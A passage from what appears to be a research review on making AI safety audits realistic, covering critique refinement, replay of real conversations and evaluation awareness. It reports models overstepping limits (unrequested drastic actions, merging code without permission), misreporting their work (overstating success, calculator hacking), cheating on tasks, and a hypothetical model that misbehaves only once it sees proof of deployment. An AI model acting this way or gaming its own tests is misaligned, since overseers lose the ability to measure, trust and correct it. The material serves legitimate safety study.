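The targets also wrote less often that they might be in a test, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. All four win rates remained well below 50%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked the real transcript more than 90% of the time.

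On Sonnet 4.6, repeated revision improved realism the most. Writing more drafts without revising them barely helped, probably because drafts from the same auditor tend to share the same flaws.

The researchers also checked whether using the extra computing for the longer audits mentioned earlier would have worked better. In those audits, the auditor had 235 turns instead of 30 and could go back and try other approaches. The researchers used one set of real transcripts to select the most realistic branch and another to calculate the reported win rate, to avoid favouring a branch that happened to do well against particular transcripts. On Sonnet 4.6, the selected branches won 18% of comparisons, while critique refinement won 28% on the same 50 seeds. The longer audits did produce more concerning behaviour when the researchers selected branches for that instead of realism.

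The same model acted as critic, selector and final judge, so some of the gain may come from fitting what that model rates as realistic. This is less of a problem than it would be with an unrelated classifier, because the model is also the target, and the purpose is to stop the target from recognising the test. But the target's answers to a prompt may not reflect everything it can detect, and all the study's measures came from prompted models. A classifier trained on the refined audits might still easily distinguish them from real deployment contexts.

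Critique refinement also gives the target model some control over its own test. The model could deliberately recommend changes that make the audit easier to pass. The researchers did not investigate this possibility, but they saw no sign of such reasoning.

### When the repair changes the test

A context can become more realistic because it no longer contains the situation the testers wanted to study. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges rate how closely each audit followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on GPT-5.5 and by less on the other three targets. Realism still improved on the seeds where the audits stayed close to their instructions.

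To find out why GPT-5.5 was different, the researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The audits stayed closer to their seeds only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. Opus 4.8 took the audit's purpose into account in about 49% of its critiques, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. It also refused more often to give feedback on high-stakes actions, which left those parts of the audit unchanged.

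The subtler requests in the refined audits also changed the kind of misbehaviour that models showed. In standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It usually did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to contact. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to go along with harmful requests inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it had not done.

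Anthropic also encountered a version of this problem with Petri 2.0. Several target models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the realism repairs, but in some transcripts they had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material. A lower rate of misbehaviour after a repair may therefore mean that the target noticed fewer opportunities to misbehave.

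For long constructed contexts, the simplest protection is to write the final request first and keep it fixed while repairing the history. The testers should then check that the target still receives everything it needs to recognise the opportunity. If the request depends on a memory entry from months earlier, a repair that adds 30 ordinary entries might prevent the system from retrieving it.

### Using real software around the target

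Ahlqvist and colleagues' second method, DISH, runs the target inside an actual coding program, as described earlier. It intercepts the program's requests to the model and the model's replies, so the auditor can still control the task. The researchers used 24 coding seeds, half of them rewordings of the other half. Only the gains in win rate on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

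Combining DISH with four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate on every target. On GPT-5.5, the win rate was 3% with DISH alone and 9% with both. DISH alone did not reduce the suspicions that targets voiced, but adding critique refinement did. The largest drop was on Opus 4.7, where the average evaluation-awareness score fell from 0.31 to 0.01.

Testers can apply the same principle to memory stores by having the product's own memory system process the constructed conversations and write the entries. The store will then have the system's usual duplicates, omissions and phrasing. The conversations still need to be realistic, since the system can only summarise what it receives.

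### What a small distance says about behaviour

Testers build realistic contexts so that the target will behave as it would in real use. Let m(x) be the probability that the target misbehaves when it receives context x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of that context in real use and in the constructed sample. Then

real rate − test rate = Σ (p(x) − q(x)) m(x).

Since m(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the target always misbehaves on contexts that are more common in real use and never on the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so the two rates can differ by at most this distance, as long as everything after the context is the same.

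This guarantee is useful for common behaviour but nearly useless for rare behaviour. If TV is 0.01, the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5% of the time, but the rates of a behaviour in constructed and real contexts could still differ by 1,000 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues list rates of misbehaviour that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, and most are below 100 per 100,000 replies. Harassment occurred in 63.4 per 100,000 and self-harm content in 3.7. At a TV of 0.01, a test could give a harassment rate anywhere from 0 to about 1,063 per 100,000 when the real rate is 63.4.

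If the real rate is 35 per 100,000, TV must be 0.000175 or less to guarantee an error of at most half that rate. By the power formula for accuracy tests, detecting a distance of that size would take about 200 million held-out contexts, even with a perfect classifier. Testers could never confirm that TV was this small, because accuracy gives only a lower bound on it.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of them. Severe cases of evading oversight, such as merging code without permission, were about as common. With a TV of 0.01 between whole sessions, a test of either behaviour would give a rate between 1% and 3%, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

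### Tells that the target responds to

The largest possible error occurs only if the target's misbehaviour depends on exactly the features that separate the samples. Suppose a tell appears in a share t₁ of real contexts and t₀ of constructed ones, and the samples are otherwise alike. If the target misbehaves at rate m₁ when the tell is present and m₀ when it is absent,

real rate − test rate = (t₁ − t₀)(m₁ − m₀).

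A classifier measures the first factor. The second is how much the target responds to the tell. If the target does not respond, the tell does not affect the result, however easily a classifier can detect it. Full stops at the end of messages probably do not affect the result, unless they help the target recognise the test.

Out-of-date memory entries may be harmful. In the invented example, suppose 36% of real contexts and 6% of constructed ones contain at least one. If the target model gives dangerous advice in 50 of 100,000 replies when the context has such an entry and in 10 of 100,000 when it does not, the overall rate is 24.4 per 100,000 in real contexts and 12.4 in constructed ones. Testing on the constructed contexts would then underestimate the real rate by about half.

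Testers can measure the second factor by adding the tell to a copy of each constructed context and comparing the target's behaviour on the two versions. To detect the difference between 50 and 10 cases per 100,000 with 80% power, they would need about 23,000 independent replies to each version. It is usually more practical to study a common behaviour that could lead to the rare one, such as relying on the out-of-date entry at all.

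Such experiments can also save effort, because testers can report a tell and leave it in place if it is hard to remove and the target behaves the same way with and without it. Kissane and colleagues made their audits much more realistic and saw no significant change in the rate of reward hacking, so the tells they removed may have had little influence on that behaviour.

### A model that waits for proof of deployment

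Features that reveal real use could matter, though people usually worry about those that reveal a test. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss a covertly misaligned model that might assume it is always in a test and misbehave only when it has positive evidence that it is not. They call a model's recognition that it is in real use "deployment awareness" and note that nobody has measured it rigorously.

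If a model misbehaves only when it sees convincing evidence of deployment, removing every sign of a test from the constructed contexts would not expose the misbehaviour. Suppose 1% of real contexts contain such evidence, such as a large codebase with years of consistent records, and no constructed context does. If the model misbehaves in all of that 1% and nowhere else, its rate is 1,000 per 100,000 in real use and zero in the test. The total variation (TV) distance due to this difference is 0.01, so the test's error of 0.01 is the largest that distance allows.

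A model that starts with even odds and weighs the evidence correctly will be 99% sure of deployment only if a context is at least 99 times as likely in real use as in a test. Testers can keep the model below that level without exactly matching how often the evidence appears in real use. If evidence found in 1% of real contexts also appears in 0.1% of constructed ones, it is only ten times as common in real use, and the model can be at most 91% sure. Adding the evidence to that 0.1% of constructed contexts lowers the total variation distance (TV) only from 0.010 to 0.009, so a classifier's accuracy would barely reflect the improvement.

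Testers who worry about this kind of model should therefore read the real contexts that the classifier most confidently labels as real. They could then add whatever makes those contexts unmistakable to the constructed sample. Some evidence will be impossible to fake, such as a response from a live service that the model can check.

Brazilek and Ornament propose changing the other sample by making real deployment look more like a test. That could also keep the model from becoming certain, but they present it as an idea for discussion, not as a method shown to work.

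### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations, which avoids most of the difficulty of constructing a history. Williams and colleagues compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release.

They first checked whether the replays looked like tests. One copy of GPT-5.2 produced the transcripts, and another classified them without information about their origin. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Obvious clues in the conventional evaluations included exam-style questions and requests to create a file called "solution.py". The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

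GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a similar pattern. It discussed how the model was being overseen in 0.12% of production conversations and in 0.84–76.0% of conventional evaluations, depending on the group. The rate in replays was again close to the production rate. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, but a new model that continues another model's conversations might detect the change of style.

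The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the production results. Some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
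| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses.

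The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but not better on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which made the simple assumption hard to beat.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for information. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. In absolute terms, the error was only 33.5 cases per 100,000, so a distance of 0.0003 between the simulated and real conditions would have been enough to allow it.

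Williams and colleagues separated errors due to the environment from errors due to the conversations. For the environment, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own production conversations in the simulator and compared the results with its actual behaviour. For the conversations, they stayed in the simulator and compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's conversations.

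The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the production software. They have since fixed this difference.

Switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's had a fairly small effect, which is reassuring for testers whose constructed histories contain another model's replies. But both models came from the same developer, and the users were real in both cases. The result also shows that testers can get a misleading answer even with an excellent history if the test connects the target to different tools or settings.

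Forecasts were less accurate when the conversations were less representative. Using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A classifier could probably tell those old conversations from current ChatGPT traffic very easily, so a large distance between two sets of conversations does not always cause a large error in behaviour.

OpenAI estimates that replay cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The published forecasts cover only the next reply, so they can miss failures that develop over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in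 production, which is good evidence that gains on tests based on real failures can carry over to real use.

### Comparing behaviour on real and constructed contexts

Testers who have permission to use real contexts can measure the error in behaviour directly. They add the same final request to real and constructed contexts, give both to the target model, and compare its responses. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention a similar method, Ivanov and Africa's LURE, which replays real agent sessions and adds a test prompt at the end.

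In the invented example, the testers ask the target to recommend a restaurant and count how often it follows a preference the user has since abandoned. It does so in 9% of the 600 held-out real contexts and 5% of the 600 constructed ones. After the same adjustment for repeated users and templates as before, the 4-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors. This is weak evidence that the constructed contexts understate the problem, and the testers would need more users and templates to be confident.

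The final request has to make sense in every context. A question about a restaurant could come from almost anyone, but a request to transfer money between company accounts would look odd after months of homework help. The real contexts would then seem as artificial as the constructed ones, and the testers would learn little about real use if the model behaved similarly in both.

Behaviour checks also need their own control, which compares the target's behaviour on two sets of real contexts. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. If the target behaves differently on real contexts from two different fortnights, testers should not expect constructed contexts to match both.

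### Telling the model that it is in a test

A more direct way to study evaluation awareness is to tell the target that it is in a test and see what changes. Two studies from November 2026 had different results.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. In each long task, the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the evaluations than in production. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test.

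The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. The researchers then varied what they told the models. Saying only that they were being evaluated caused no significant change in the success rate. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one both changed it substantially, in opposite directions.

The other study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tested whether models would cheat on a task with an obvious opportunity to do so. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

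The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Testing was expensive, so peralice chose the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour elsewhere may depend on recognising an obvious trap.

The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added announces a test and also states that it measures behaviour, so a model could easily infer that cheating would count against it. Information about the objective also made the difference in Hsu and Arnesen's study. The models and tasks differed too, and Fable 5.2 may respond more strongly than the six models in that study.

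If the test's objective matters most, the worst clues in a constructed context are those that reveal what the testers want to know. A history in which every session mentions the user's medication suggests a test of medical advice, even if each session is convincing by itself. Testers can ask a separate copy of the target model what each context might be testing, and compare its guesses for real and constructed contexts.

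Knowing how often a model recognises a test is not enough to correct the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports high scores for evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts. According to the scoring guide, a high score means that the awareness influenced a specific choice. But cheema argues that the card barely indicates whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

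Testers can run the added-line experiment on their own constructed contexts, using one line that only announces a test and another that also states its purpose. A large change in the target's behaviour shows that the behaviour depends on what the target is told about the test. If nothing changes, the target may behave the same way in tests and in real use, or it may have identified the test before reading the line. Adding the same lines to real contexts helps separate these explanations, because the target is much less likely to have already identified those contexts as tests.
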